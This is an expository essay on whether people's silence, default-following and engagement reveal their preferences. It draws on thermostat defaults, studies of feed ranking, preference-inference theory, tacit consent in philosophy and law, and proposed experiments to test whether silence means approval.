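People who procrastinate intend to change a setting but put it off, so their inaction is weak evidence of what they want. In Sacramento, households that had to sign up for a tariff could do so only until 1 June 2012, while those that SMUD had enrolled could leave at any time. If procrastination were the main reason households kept their default, the deadline should have pushed those with the most to gain into joining. On the time-of-use tariff, each extra dollar of gain raised sign-ups by only about 0.03%, and the critical-peak tariff showed no consistent pattern.

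Fowlie and colleagues conclude that inattention is the best explanation. Inattention may have been sensible, since the new tariffs would have changed the monthly bill by less than $10 for more than nine in ten households. A reminder before the second summer led some of the enrolled households to drop out, as one would expect if they had forgotten about the tariff. When people haven't considered a choice, they are about equally likely to stay silent whether or not the setting suits them, so their silence is very weak evidence of what they prefer. At most it shows that they expected little to be at stake.

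However, people who ignore one decision may pay attention to the next. The households that stayed only because of the default cut their electricity use by about 0.24 kWh per peak hour on critical days, compared with 0.66 kWh for those that had chosen to join. Their reductions grew in the second summer, while those of the households that had signed up tended to shrink. Their air conditioning use was a better sign of how they were coping than their staying enrolled.

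Defaults also have more influence on people in a hurry. *The Limits of Defaults*, by White and colleagues (2021), reports four experiments in which a default had a larger effect when people decided quickly and little or no effect when they took longer. If people kept defaults purely because they agreed with them, the time they took shouldn't matter. When a thermostat changes its schedule overnight, the household has no moment to decide, so people probably give its defaults very little thought.

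Some people treat a default as a recommendation. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters judge how much each study's design made the default look like advice, made it look like the status quo, or made it hard to leave. Defaults that looked like advice or the status quo had larger effects. Difficulty of leaving showed no clear effect, but the studies hardly varied it. Governments and companies do vary it. Chile, for example, once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, and later required a notarised statement.

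The pension data offer less support for the advice explanation. Goldin and Reck point out that employees who had joined the firm before automatic enrolment didn't move their contributions to the new 3% default, as they might have if they had taken it as the employer's advice. A background system may carry more authority, since people buy a learning thermostat partly because they expect it to choose better settings than they would. If they keep its settings out of trust, their silence reflects that trust and gives the company no independent evidence that the settings are right.

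Attachment is harder to classify. Someone who has come to like a bedroom at 66°F does prefer it, and changing the temperature would make them worse off. But they might have come to like 68°F if the thermostat had started there, so their contentment doesn't show that 66°F was the better choice.

### Recovering preferences by varying the default

Goldin and Reck's method works without knowing why people follow a default. It needs only the share of people who choose an option under each of two defaults, and it rests on four assumptions:

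1. The default doesn't change what people want.
2. Chance, or something equivalent to it, decides who gets which default.
3. Anyone who would make the same choice under both defaults wants what they choose.
4. Nobody does the opposite of whatever the default is.

Suppose a utility enrols a random half of its customers in a programme by default and invites the other half to join. In this invented example, 90% of the first group stay enrolled and 40% of the second group join.

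The 40% who join when they have to ask would also stay if the utility enrolled them, by the fourth assumption. They consistently choose "in". The 10% who leave when enrolled would likewise not have signed up, so they consistently choose "out". Together they make up 50% of customers, and 40 ÷ 50 = 80% of them want to be in. In general, if Y₁ is the share who are in when "in" is the default and Y₀ the share when "out" is the default:

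share of consistent choosers who want in = Y₀ / (Y₀ + 1 − Y₁)

The other half of the customers follow the default, so their choices don't show what they want. The programme suits 40% of all customers if none of this half want to be in it, and 90% if all of them do. A larger sample wouldn't narrow that range.

The range gets wider if some people defy defaults, perhaps because they resent being steered. At most 10% of customers could be doing this, because only 10% opted out when the default was "in". If all of them were defying the default, they would also make up 10 percentage points of the 40% who joined when the default was "out". That would leave 30% who choose "in" under either default and nobody who always chooses "out". The share of all customers who want to be in could then be anything from 30% to 100%.

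People who follow the default may not want the same things as everyone else. If they did, the answer would be 80%. In the pension data that Goldin and Reck examined, 63.2% of employees chose consistently, and 77.7% of those wanted to be in the plan. But groups of employees who were less swayed by the default were also more likely to want to join, so those who followed it were probably less keen. After adjusting for pay, age, sex and race, Goldin and Reck estimated that 75% of all employees wanted to be in. The estimate was 69% under a model in which people follow defaults when they have little at stake. Without such assumptions, the figure could be anywhere from 49.1% to 85.9%.

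A better way to learn about people who follow defaults is to get some of them to choose. Suppose the utility makes both joining and leaving much easier for a random group of customers, and participation in that group becomes 80% when the default is "in" and 50% when it is "out". Then 50% choose "in" under either default, and 20% choose "out" under either default. The easier process has turned another 20% of customers into consistent choosers. Half of these new choosers want in, compared with 80% of the original ones. The share of all customers who want in could now be anywhere from 50% to 80%, a narrower range than before.

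In Sacramento, about 20% of households joined the critical-peak tariff when they had to opt in, and 96% stayed on it when they were enrolled by default. By the same arithmetic, only 24% of households would have made the same choice under either default, and about 83% of those wanted the tariff. The share of all households that wanted it could be anywhere from 20% to 96%. Even the 83% depends on the third assumption, which looks doubtful when so many households left a tariff that would have saved them money. They may have disliked watching the clock or misjudged their bills. The method removes the influence of the default but can't correct choices that people would regret under either one.

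The two modes of Nest's Smart Schedule have opposite defaults, but comparing them would not satisfy the second assumption because users choose their own mode. Those who want fewer changes may choose the one that asks first.

### When accepting the default matched people's answers

In one experiment, reported in *Bsmooth* (Gonçalves and Jagadish, 2016), accepting a default was nearly as informative as answering a question. The experiment involved software that interprets searches of a film database. If someone types "tom hanks", the software has to determine whether this is the name of a person, a character or a film. It offers its best guess as the default, which the user can change.

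In one experiment, researchers paid crowd workers $0.10 a time to choose the meanings of 62 search terms from five options each. For each term, ten workers started with nothing selected and ticked the best match or matches. Another ten started with the software's top guess selected. That guess was right for 37 of the 62 terms, but the most popular choice in the second group was right for 54. Workers had corrected many of the software's mistakes, even though accepting its guesses would have been easier.

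On average, workers chose the default option about 5 percentage points more often when it was already selected than when they chose freely. Gonçalves and Jagadish then repeated the experiment with a default they knew was wrong, the software's lowest-ranked guess. Workers again chose the default about 5 points more often when it was already selected.

The version with wrong defaults is the stronger evidence. Suppose a share L of workers accept whatever they see and the rest choose as they would have without a default, so that a share p of the rest pick the default option. Then:

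share accepting = L + (1 − L) × p

For "angelina jolie", the default was correct. Workers chose it 71% of the time when nothing was preselected and 80% of the time when it was preselected. That 9-point gap would fit an L of 31%, because most workers who accepted the default blindly would have chosen it anyway. With ten workers, the gap could also be chance. For "forrest gump", the share choosing the wrong default rose from 0% to 10%, which implies an L of 10%. When almost nobody would choose an option freely, nearly everyone who accepts it as the default is accepting blindly. The average gap of 5 points for wrong defaults therefore suggests that only about one worker in 20 accepted blindly.

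Several features of the task made acceptance informative. The workers were paid to answer the question in front of them. They could see all five options and change the default with a click, and they had to describe their choices briefly, which made them think. They had no personal stake in the answer and no reason to put it off. A household whose thermostat lowers the temperature at 2 a.m. is in almost the opposite position. Even in a real search engine, as Gonçalves and Jagadish note, someone who does nothing after a search may be satisfied or may have given up.

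### How a default can confirm itself

Bsmooth counts accepting a default as evidence that the person prefers it, so the software's guess can become evidence for the same guess. This did little harm when 5% of people accepted defaults blindly, but it can do serious harm when most people do.

Suppose 60% of households would prefer a night-time setpoint of 68°F to 66°F, but a thermostat company guesses 66°F for its new model. Of its customers, 80% keep whatever setpoint they are given, and the other 20% pick the one they like. The thermostat data would then show 80% + (20% × 0.4) = 88% of households using 66°F. If the company had guessed 68°F, the data would show 92% using 68°F, so either guess would look very successful.

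If the learning software treats each household's setting as its preference, it will estimate that 88% of people want 66°F. The standard error of that estimate is about 3 percentage points with 100 households and about 0.3 with 10,000. More data shrinks the standard error without correcting the estimate, and the software may then apply the setting to more homes or start to treat the remaining overrides as noise. Some systems also change the setting further when nobody objects, as Seasonal Savings does when it lowers the heating again.

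Safeguards against unreliable feedback can make the problem worse. Bsmooth weighs users' choices against the software's original guess, and gives the choices more weight when they agree. It measures disagreement by entropy, which runs from 0 when everyone picks the same option to 1 when the choices are evenly split. Gonçalves and Jagadish set the boundary between clear and ambiguous feedback at about 0.75. Relying on agreement makes sense when people are choosing for themselves, because agreement then suggests that the question has a clear answer. But the thermostat company's customers are really split 60 to 40, which has an entropy of 0.97 and would count as ambiguous, while the record of 88 to 12 has an entropy of 0.53 and would count as clear. Blind acceptance makes the record look closer to unanimous, so the software would give it more weight even though it is less reliable.

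The company can break this loop by giving a random half of its customers a default of 68°F instead of 66°F. Of the customers who start at 66°F, 12% would switch to 68°F, and of those who start at 68°F, 8% would switch to 66°F. By Goldin and Reck's method, 20% of customers choose the same temperature whichever default they get, and 60% of those want 68°F. The company would still have to find out whether the other 80% have similar preferences, but it would no longer mistake their inaction for a preference for 66°F.

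Without that comparison, mistakes in one generation of settings can carry over to the next. Most of the Californian thermostats that Méndez and colleagues followed ran only on factory schedules, so a manufacturer that based its next schedule on the temperatures in those homes would mostly be copying its last one.

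## When behaviour departs from what people want

A manufacturer that copies the temperatures in people's homes assumes that people chose them. Under the theory of revealed preference, which the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938, economists infer that somebody who chooses one option when they could have had another prefers the first.

The theory includes a test called the weak axiom of revealed preference. A household that picks 64°F when it could have had 70°F should not pick 70°F on another occasion when it could have had 64°F. If it does, no single ranking of temperatures can explain both choices.

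### What makes a choice evidence

The inference works only if the person knew about both options, wanted the same things on both occasions, and was actually deciding. In *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) define revealed preferences as the choices people make among the options they notice, which includes the first condition. They contrast these with considered preferences, the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control.

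In the 1970s the economist Amartya Sen objected that even a deliberate choice can have causes other than preference. People also act out of habit, on mistaken beliefs, or out of commitment, which for Sen means doing something because it seems right, even if it leaves them worse off. Someone who keeps the heating at 64°F may like cool rooms, may have grown up in a cold house and never thought about it, or may wrongly believe that a warmer setting would double the bill. Or they may be cold but think that people ought to burn less gas. All four have a "revealed preference" for 64°F, but the last would probably turn the heating up if the house switched to cheap, clean heat.

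People who don't know that a choice was made for them haven't weighed the options, so a record of those choices can make stable preferences look inconsistent. Suppose a household has always liked 68°F, and its thermostat gradually lowers the setpoint to 66°F without anyone noticing. An economist who counted each setting as the household's choice would conclude that it preferred 68°F to 66°F in November and 66°F to 68°F in December, and so failed Samuelson's test.

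### Two selves and one feed

Readers of a feed do make choices, often every few seconds. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that these choices can mislead even a company that cares only about its users' happiness. It compares the company to the host of a party where a guest has emptied a bowl of potato crisps. The host may refill the bowl even though the guest was hoping somebody would take it away, whereas refilling a bowl of salad would probably have been right.

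Their model splits the reader into an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each post has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, in which case the reader moves on to the next post without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value v from each post until it has had enough, and after each post it wants to continue with probability q. Reading a post also takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere.

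A session therefore has two parts. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1−q) posts on average. The second lasts for as long as the impulsive self stays hooked, an average of p/(1−p) further posts, which cost time and give the reflective self nothing. Adding the parts gives:

average posts viewed = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

average value = (v − W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and stays away if the average value would be negative. Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so the reflective self wants five posts. The table shows what happens as the posts get harder to resist.

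| Chance that a post hooks the reader (p) | Average posts viewed | Average value of a session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the reader stays away) | 0 |

If a social media company can see only how long sessions last, everything seems to be going well as it makes posts harder to resist, because sessions get longer until the user suddenly deletes the app. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users of social media quit altogether.

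Longer sessions can also mean that the reader is better off. If p is 0 and the company finds posts that hold the reflective self's interest for longer, so that the reflective self wants nine posts instead of five, the average session is worth 18. The reader views nine posts, as in the third row of the table, but gets three times the value, so the company can't tell the two cases apart from session length alone.

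More often, posts that are harder to resist are also more enjoyable. Suppose the average value of a post starts at 3 and rises by the same amount as p. The value of a session then rises from 10 to about 11.5 when p reaches 0.55, and falls to zero when p is about 0.94. A company that maximised session length would raise p to 0.94, where people view about 20 posts and gain nothing on balance. A company that stopped at 0.55 would make its readers happier than one that avoided tempting posts.

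Engagement can be a misleading measure of what people want even when it isn't compulsive. Someone may spend longer watching a series of ten instructional videos than a single good one, even though the single video would have served them better.

### How much a click is worth

Clicks can mislead even without the inner conflict described by the two-selves model. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a service whose users always pick the best option available. On each visit the service shows two items, and the user picks one or does something else, which is worth 0 on average. Popular items are worth 1 on average to everybody. Niche items are worth −1 to most people and a great deal to a few.

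Suppose one user in 100 loves niche items and values them at 99. If the service shows two popular items, users pick one on about 84% of visits. If it replaces one of the popular items with a niche item, most users pick something on only 76% of visits. The few fans now pick something on nearly every visit, but their rate can rise by at most 16 percentage points, and they are too few for that to offset the drop among everyone else. A service that maximises engagement will therefore never show niche items if the fans are rare enough.

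The value to users looks very different. A visit with two popular items is worth about 1.86 on average, because the user gets the best of three options. For a fan, a niche item raises this to about 99. Averaged over all users, only 1 in 100 of whom are fans, the gain is nearly 1 per visit, an increase of about half.

The service can capture most of this gain without measuring anyone's happiness. Besbes and colleagues propose starting every user with one popular and one niche item, and switching to two popular ones once the user's picks suggest they are less likely than average to be a fan. If the service gives each visit 99% of the weight of the one before, this policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises the value to users by 53.4%. For a service that counts only the next visit, engagement falls by 10.6% and the value to users rises by 29.3%. The size of these gains depends on the assumption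 that a few people benefit enormously, though simulations with other distributions gave similar results.

A click shows that an item was better than the alternatives on offer, but not by how much, and it shows nothing about items the service never offered. Similarly, a household that never overrides its thermostat might be much happier at a temperature it has never tried.

### Asking people about their feeds

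*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined how far engagement departs from what people say they want. The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked, for each tweet, whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

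People rated the tweets chosen by the algorithm slightly higher overall than those in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations. They rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower, and these were much angrier than the chronological set's political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had already shown that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking. People's behaviour therefore agreed weakly with their ratings for tweets in general, but conflicted with their ratings for political tweets.

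Milli and colleagues then reordered each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry and less partisan. It also had fewer hostile tweets, but almost entirely because people had rejected tweets from the other political side and attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People who get the feed they ask for may therefore see fewer opposing views. However, the new feeds were drawn from only about 20 tweets per person, about half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. With a larger pool, people might have accepted civil tweets from their opponents.

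More recent experiments have let people describe the feed they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of participants preferred a feed based on an interview about their wishes, but 29% preferred the baseline feed and 23% had no preference. A second group described their wishes through a structured manual process, and their feeds did no better than the baseline, so the way a system asks evidently matters.

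Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied Americans aged 18 to 24 who used social media for news. Of the 38 who passed the other checks, 34 showed a gap between the news they said they wanted and the posts they engaged with. Twenty of these 34 then built a feed for an imaginary person. They rated it more satisfying than a feed designed to maximise engagement, and it drew on more reliable sources. The researchers used an imaginary person to reduce the pressure on participants to make themselves look good, but people may choose worthier news for somebody else than they would want for themselves.

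In a larger experiment that tested the ranking itself, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on wellbeing. This is only weak evidence that the extra engagement was worthless, because a feed is a small part of most people's lives and a better one might not change how satisfied they are with life as a whole.

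### The same behaviour from opposite wishes

Researchers might hope that a large enough record of behaviour would eventually show which actions were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it wouldn't. They describe a person by two unknowns. One is the reward function R, which gives the value the person places on every action in every situation. The other is the planner p, which covers everything that turns those values into behaviour, including habits, biases and errors. An observer sees only the result:

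p(R) = behaviour

For any behaviour and any R, some planner connects the two. Suppose somebody scrolls through a feed until 2 a.m. every night. These accounts all fit:

| What the person wants | How the person turns wishes into actions |
|---|---|
| To scroll until 2 a.m. | Does exactly what they want |
| Nothing in particular | Scrolls until 2 a.m. whatever they want |
| Anything except scrolling until 2 a.m. | Always does what they least want |
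| To sleep, though they enjoy some of the posts | Finds it hard to stop |

Most people would pick the last account. Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well, but doing so here leads to the wrong ones. The first three accounts need little more than the record of behaviour and a short instruction. The fourth is longer because it also has to specify how tempting each kind of post is, how tired the person gets and how much they mind. Reversing both what the person wants and how they err gives another account of almost the same length.

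More data can't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Without further assumptions, whatever an assistant does, its shortfall will be at least half the worst possible for some set of wishes the person might have.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about which wishes are likely and what counts as a mistake. People make such assumptions all the time, and often agree that a friend is being foolish. Kleinberg and colleagues make one when they treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual preferences. That seems reasonable for crisps, but someone who thinks their reflective self is too strict could reject it, and nobody could refute them from a record of their snacking. Designers can still make progress once they settle on such assumptions. According to *Learning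 the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), several methods infer preferences better by modelling people's uncertainty or errors, but they assume that the way people act doesn't change over time.

Experiments can reveal some errors that observation can't. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a user who repeatedly picks among options and learns how often each one works. Suppose a biased user recognises every success but mistakes half of all failures for successes. An option that works 60% of the time seems to work 80% of the time, since 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. This user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option really works 80% of the time, so an observer who sees only their choices can't tell the two apart.

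The result is different for confirmation bias, where people discount a disappointment more heavily the more they expected to be pleased. An observer can test for this bias by making an option the user already trusts strongly fail several times in a row. A biased user keeps choosing the option after an unbiased one would have given up on it. But this requires giving people bad results on purpose, and the proof applies to idealised users who follow a particular learning rule.

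### When the system changes what people want

What a system shows people can also change what they like. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because there is more material for them. Training a recommender to maximise long-run engagement therefore rewards it for moving people towards those tastes. Engagement figures would then be high, because people would like what they were getting.

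To detect such changes, Carroll and colleagues estimate how a person's tastes would have developed without the recommender. They then value everything the person picked in two ways:

shift = value to the person they have become − value to the person they would have been

If the shift is large, the recommendations look good only by standards the recommender helped create. Carroll and colleagues use a recommender that shows items at random as a stand-in for having no recommender. In their test with simulated users, a recommender trained for long-run engagement scored 35% worse than one that took only the next choice into account, which scored 40% worse than one penalised for shifting users' tastes. Carroll and colleagues say nobody has yet measured how much unwanted change happens in practice.

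In the experiment on X, among people who had used the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. The opinions of those who switched also became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations. Turning the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect, and Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is partly because people keep following the accounts it led them to. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts people follow, so the chronological baseline that Milli and colleagues used also partly reflects earlier recommendations, as they acknowledge.

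It is hard to tell whether the people who followed new accounts had changed their tastes or had found something they would always have liked. Even if their tastes had changed, they may have been glad of it. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that penalising every departure from a random feed ignores this possibility. They argue that a system needs to know people's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, likes a film but wishes they didn't. One of the authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and so would welcome a recipe app that brought this about.

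Ashton and Franklin suggest asking for consent before showing something likely to change a person's tastes, much as film ratings warn viewers. A system could also tell people what it has inferred, such as a fondness for 1970s musicals, and let them reject it. They concede that a system could get around these safeguards by also changing people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own tastes. Nest takes a step towards such consent by inviting households to join Seasonal Savings, but it asks them only about a change in temperature and not whether they would mind getting used to a cooler house.

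### The case for trusting behaviour

A system could ask people what they want instead of watching what they do, but most people don't answer, as happened with the Oregon surveys of Seasonal Savings users. Kleinberg and colleagues note that surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than behaviour does, and Kim and colleagues note that nobody could rate every post they see. Those who do answer may not report their preferences accurately, and the wording of a question can change their answers.

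Stated preferences also predict behaviour poorly. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) report in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that developers have widely abandoned recommenders based on people's ratings for this reason. That is a serious drawback for a company trying to predict clicks, but it doesn't show that clicks are a better guide to what people want, because the dispute is about whether behaviour reflects their wishes.

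Behaviour may still reflect a person's preferences more accurately than what they say. Someone who says they want serious news but reads celebrity gossip may have poor self-control, or they may have given the answer that sounded better. A designer who treats the answer as the real preference is overruling what the person did. Franklin and colleagues point out that there is no neutral way to decide which preference is real. Many philosophers and economists define a person's true interests as what they would want after calm, informed reflection, but some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

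Experts' ideas of a better feed can also disappoint the people who get it. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, which promoted material such as constructive posts and reliable news, for up to six months. The alternatives slightly reduced hostility between supporters of different parties, by about 0.03 standard deviations, but people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The result suggests that designers should be cautious about deciding for users what a better feed is. It isn't evidence against asking users what they want, because the alternative feeds pursued social goals and not users' stated wishes.

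Kleinberg and colleagues propose using a small number of survey answers to check whether engagement is a good guide to what people want. For example, a company could ask people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. In the model, if satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the posts are valuable but hard to resist, and the company should rely less on engagement. If satisfaction keeps rising, the far larger record of behaviour is probably safe to use.

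### People who made no choice

This debate is about how to interpret what people did. It is much less useful when a thermostat lowers the temperature at night and nobody in the house notices.

The worry about paternalism, that designers will replace people's judgement with their own, applies only when people have made a judgement. A household that doesn't know about a setting hasn't made one, and the designer has already decided for it. Leaving the house at 66°F therefore defers to the household no more than returning it to 68°F would. Companies can't defend a setting as the user's choice merely because the user never objected to it.

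The critics' arguments are also hard to apply to people who rarely give feedback. In the two-selves model, the impulsive self has to do something the reflective self regrets, but a sleeping family has done nothing, and neither has a reader who never scrolled as far as the fortieth post. Surveying them might help, but people who ignore their thermostat probably also ignore emails about it, so most answers are likely to come from people who had already noticed what it was doing.

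Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies in full, since never touching the thermostat is consistent with every possible preference about temperature. However, one part of the explanation is easier to establish here than in the case of the late-night scroller. Deciding whether the scroller is making a mistake requires a judgment about what is good for them, whereas researchers can find out whether a household noticed a colder bedroom without taking any view on how warm a bedroom should be. They still won't know what an unaware household would prefer, but they will know which households had any chance to object.

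## When silence can count as approval, and how to test it

If a household knew its bedrooms would be colder and could have objected but didn't, it has in some sense approved. Approval can mean contentment, which is a state of mind, or consent, which one person gives another and which changes what the other is allowed to do. A family that slept happily through a two-degree cut was content with it but had not consented to it.

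### Silence in a boardroom

Philosophers have argued about silent consent mostly because of John Locke, who held that people tacitly consent to a government by living in its territory. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, starts with an easier case. A chairman announces that the next board meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and that attendance is compulsory, then asks for objections. If nobody speaks, the members have consented as fully as if they had shouted "aye", so the chairman may move the meeting and they have to attend.

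Simmons sets five conditions for taking silence as consent:

1. The situation clearly calls for consent, and the person is aware of this.
2. There is a definite and reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting doesn't have extremely harmful consequences for the person.

A board member who was asleep fails the first condition. The fourth would fail if objectors had to perform a back handspring, and the fifth if the chairman had them sacked and imprisoned. Ordinary awkwardness doesn't invalidate consent, so a member who dislikes Tuesdays but keeps quiet for fear of losing a lift to the station has still consented, even though they are unhappy about it. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, a summary of an earlier version of the argument, describes approval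 as a separate, "attitudinal" sense of consent, which Simmons considers irrelevant to political obligation.

Simmons also distinguishes giving consent from acting in a way that only implies it, for example by showing that one would have agreed if asked. Even if a family liked the cooler nights, their thermostat's log is at best evidence that they would have agreed to them if asked.

Other philosophers disagree about how strict to be. Under Joseph Raz's demanding definition, quoted in *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, doing nothing counts as consent only if the person believes it will change what somebody else has a right or duty to do. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, defends a looser definition of tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, reads Locke's tacit consent as a reasonable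 presumption, which evidence can overturn, that a person has actually consented. A company that adopted Davis's reading would still have to drop the presumption if it learned that most of its silent customers had never heard of the change.

### What the law accepts

Contract law doesn't usually treat silence as acceptance. In the English case of Felthouse v Bindley (1862), a man offered his nephew £30 15s for a horse and wrote that he would consider it his if he heard no more. The nephew didn't reply, but he told an auctioneer to keep the horse out of a sale. The auctioneer sold it by mistake, and the uncle sued him and lost. The court thought the nephew had meant to sell at that price but had never accepted the offer. Courts make exceptions, for instance when the parties' past dealings make it reasonable to expect the person receiving an offer to say so if they refuse it.

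European data protection law is firmer. Recital 32, one of the numbered explanatory passages that open the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), rules out "silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity" as consent (European Union, *GDPR Recitals*, 2016). The EU's highest court, the CJEU, explained the reasoning in *Planet49* (2019). In 2013 the company Planet49 ran an online lottery whose entry form had a pre-ticked box allowing it to track entrants' browsing for advertising. A German appeal court had accepted the box because users would realise they could untick it.

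The EU court disagreed and held that consent requires active behaviour. It said that in practice nobody could establish objectively whether a person who left the tick in place had agreed, since they might not have read the text or even noticed the box. An engineer looking at a thermostat log with no overrides has the same difficulty. The court added that pressing the button to enter the lottery wasn't consent to the tracking either, because consent has to be specific. People must also be able to withdraw consent at any time, according to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators (EDPB, 2026).

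These rules govern personal data, so they apply to a thermostat's motion-sensor records but not to the living room's temperature. Consent is also only one of several legal grounds for using data, so a company can comply with the law and still know very little about what its customers want.

### The five conditions in three systems

The table applies Simmons's conditions to a thermostat that rewrites its own schedule, a demand response event and the order of posts in a feed.

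| Condition | Schedule change | Demand response event | Feed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person knows that consent is in question | Only if they read the notification | If they saw the message | No |
| There is a known period and method for objecting | A method, but no period | Yes, until the event ends | Neither, for the order as a whole |
| The deadline is clear | No | Yes | No |
| Objecting is easy | Yes, with access to the controls | Yes, unless the utility locks the setting | Only one post at a time |
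| Objecting has no severe cost | Yes | Usually, though the household may lose a credit | Usually |

A voluntary demand response event most closely resembles the boardroom example. Someone who reads the message, knows how to opt out and stays in has arguably consented to that afternoon's event. But fewer than half of the Colorado participants in Guidehouse's survey knew that an event had taken place, and most of those who knew and stayed in had noticed a change in comfort. So the people most likely to have consented were often uncomfortable. In contrast, a family sleeping through a new schedule on a winter night may be comfortable without having been asked. Even in the best case, the person who read the message consented only for themselves, not for their guests.

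A company can meet most of the missing conditions by changing its messages and controls. But it can't ensure that people are content by redesigning the choice, so it has to measure whether they are.

### Asking whether people noticed

To measure a noticing rate, a company can make a change that it knows about and then ask. It picks homes at random, lowers the night-time setpoint by 1°F in half of them and leaves the rest alone. A week later it asks a random sample from both halves whether the temperature at home has seemed any different. It needs the unchanged homes because some people report changes that never happened. If p is the share who report a change in the altered homes and f is the share who do so in the unaltered ones:

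noticing rate = (p − f) / (1 − f)

This assumes that people who miss the real change are as likely as anyone else to imagine one. For Guidehouse's two surveys, the formula gives the same noticing rate as before, about a third. With 400 answers from each half, the margin of error on such a rate would be 6 or 7 percentage points.

The result limits how strongly silence can count as evidence of approval. If two thirds of discontented households never notice a change, the likelihood ratio for silence can't rise above 1.5. Discontented people probably notice more often than others, so it would help to ask respondents which temperature they prefer and work out how often those who want a warmer room notice a change.

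The survey costs little, but the company needs new homes for each round because someone who has answered a question about the temperature will pay attention to it for a while. A feed's operator could run a similar test by placing a few friends' posts lower for a week, then asking readers whether they had seen less of anyone than usual. That might hide real news from them, which is a reason to keep the test short and leave out close family.

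### Moving the setting both ways

A noticing rate doesn't show which setting people like. To test that, a company can randomly assign homes to small changes in opposite directions. Suppose it warms 1,000 homes by 1°F, cools another 1,000 by 1°F and leaves 1,000 alone. Over the next week, people override the setting in 4% of the homes in each changed group and in 3% of the homes left alone.

Silence in this case is barely evidence of which setting people prefer. Whether homes were cooled or warmed, 96% stayed silent, and either change produced only one extra override per hundred homes. An engineer who had only cooled homes would have had no warmed homes to compare them with, and might have reported that people accept cooler rooms.

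Equal override rates can have several causes. People may not notice a difference of 1°F, or may notice and not mind. Or half of them may want a warmer home and half a cooler one, so that each change annoys as many households as it pleases. Asking people whether they noticed the change would identify the first cause, and testing larger changes would help identify the others. If 3°F of warming led to overrides in 5% of homes and 3°F of cooling in 15%, people would evidently mind the cold more. The direction of each override also matters, since someone in a cooled home who turns the heating down further isn't objecting to the cooling.

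The test needs a lot of homes. With 1,000 in each group, the gap between 3% and 4% could easily be chance, and a company that wanted an 80% probability of detecting it would need about 5,300 per group. That is difficult for a small electricity cooperative, though not for Google. The test also gives some households a setting they like less, and in winter the warmed homes use more energy. A utility could reduce the harm by varying a change it already planned. If it would normally raise setpoints by 4°F in every home, for example, it could raise them by 3°F in some and 5°F in others.

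The design resembles the method of recovering preferences from varied defaults, except that it counts objections instead of the settings people end up with.

### Surveying a random sample

The obvious way to learn whether silent people are content is to ask some of them. If 400 randomly chosen people answer, the margin of error on a percentage is at most

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) ≈ 0.049

or about 5 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many answers. However, the formula assumes that the people who reply are like those who don't. In Oregon's summer survey about 7% of participants replied. At that rate, 400 answers take about 5,700 invitations, and if 80% of those who replied were content, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 6% to 99%.

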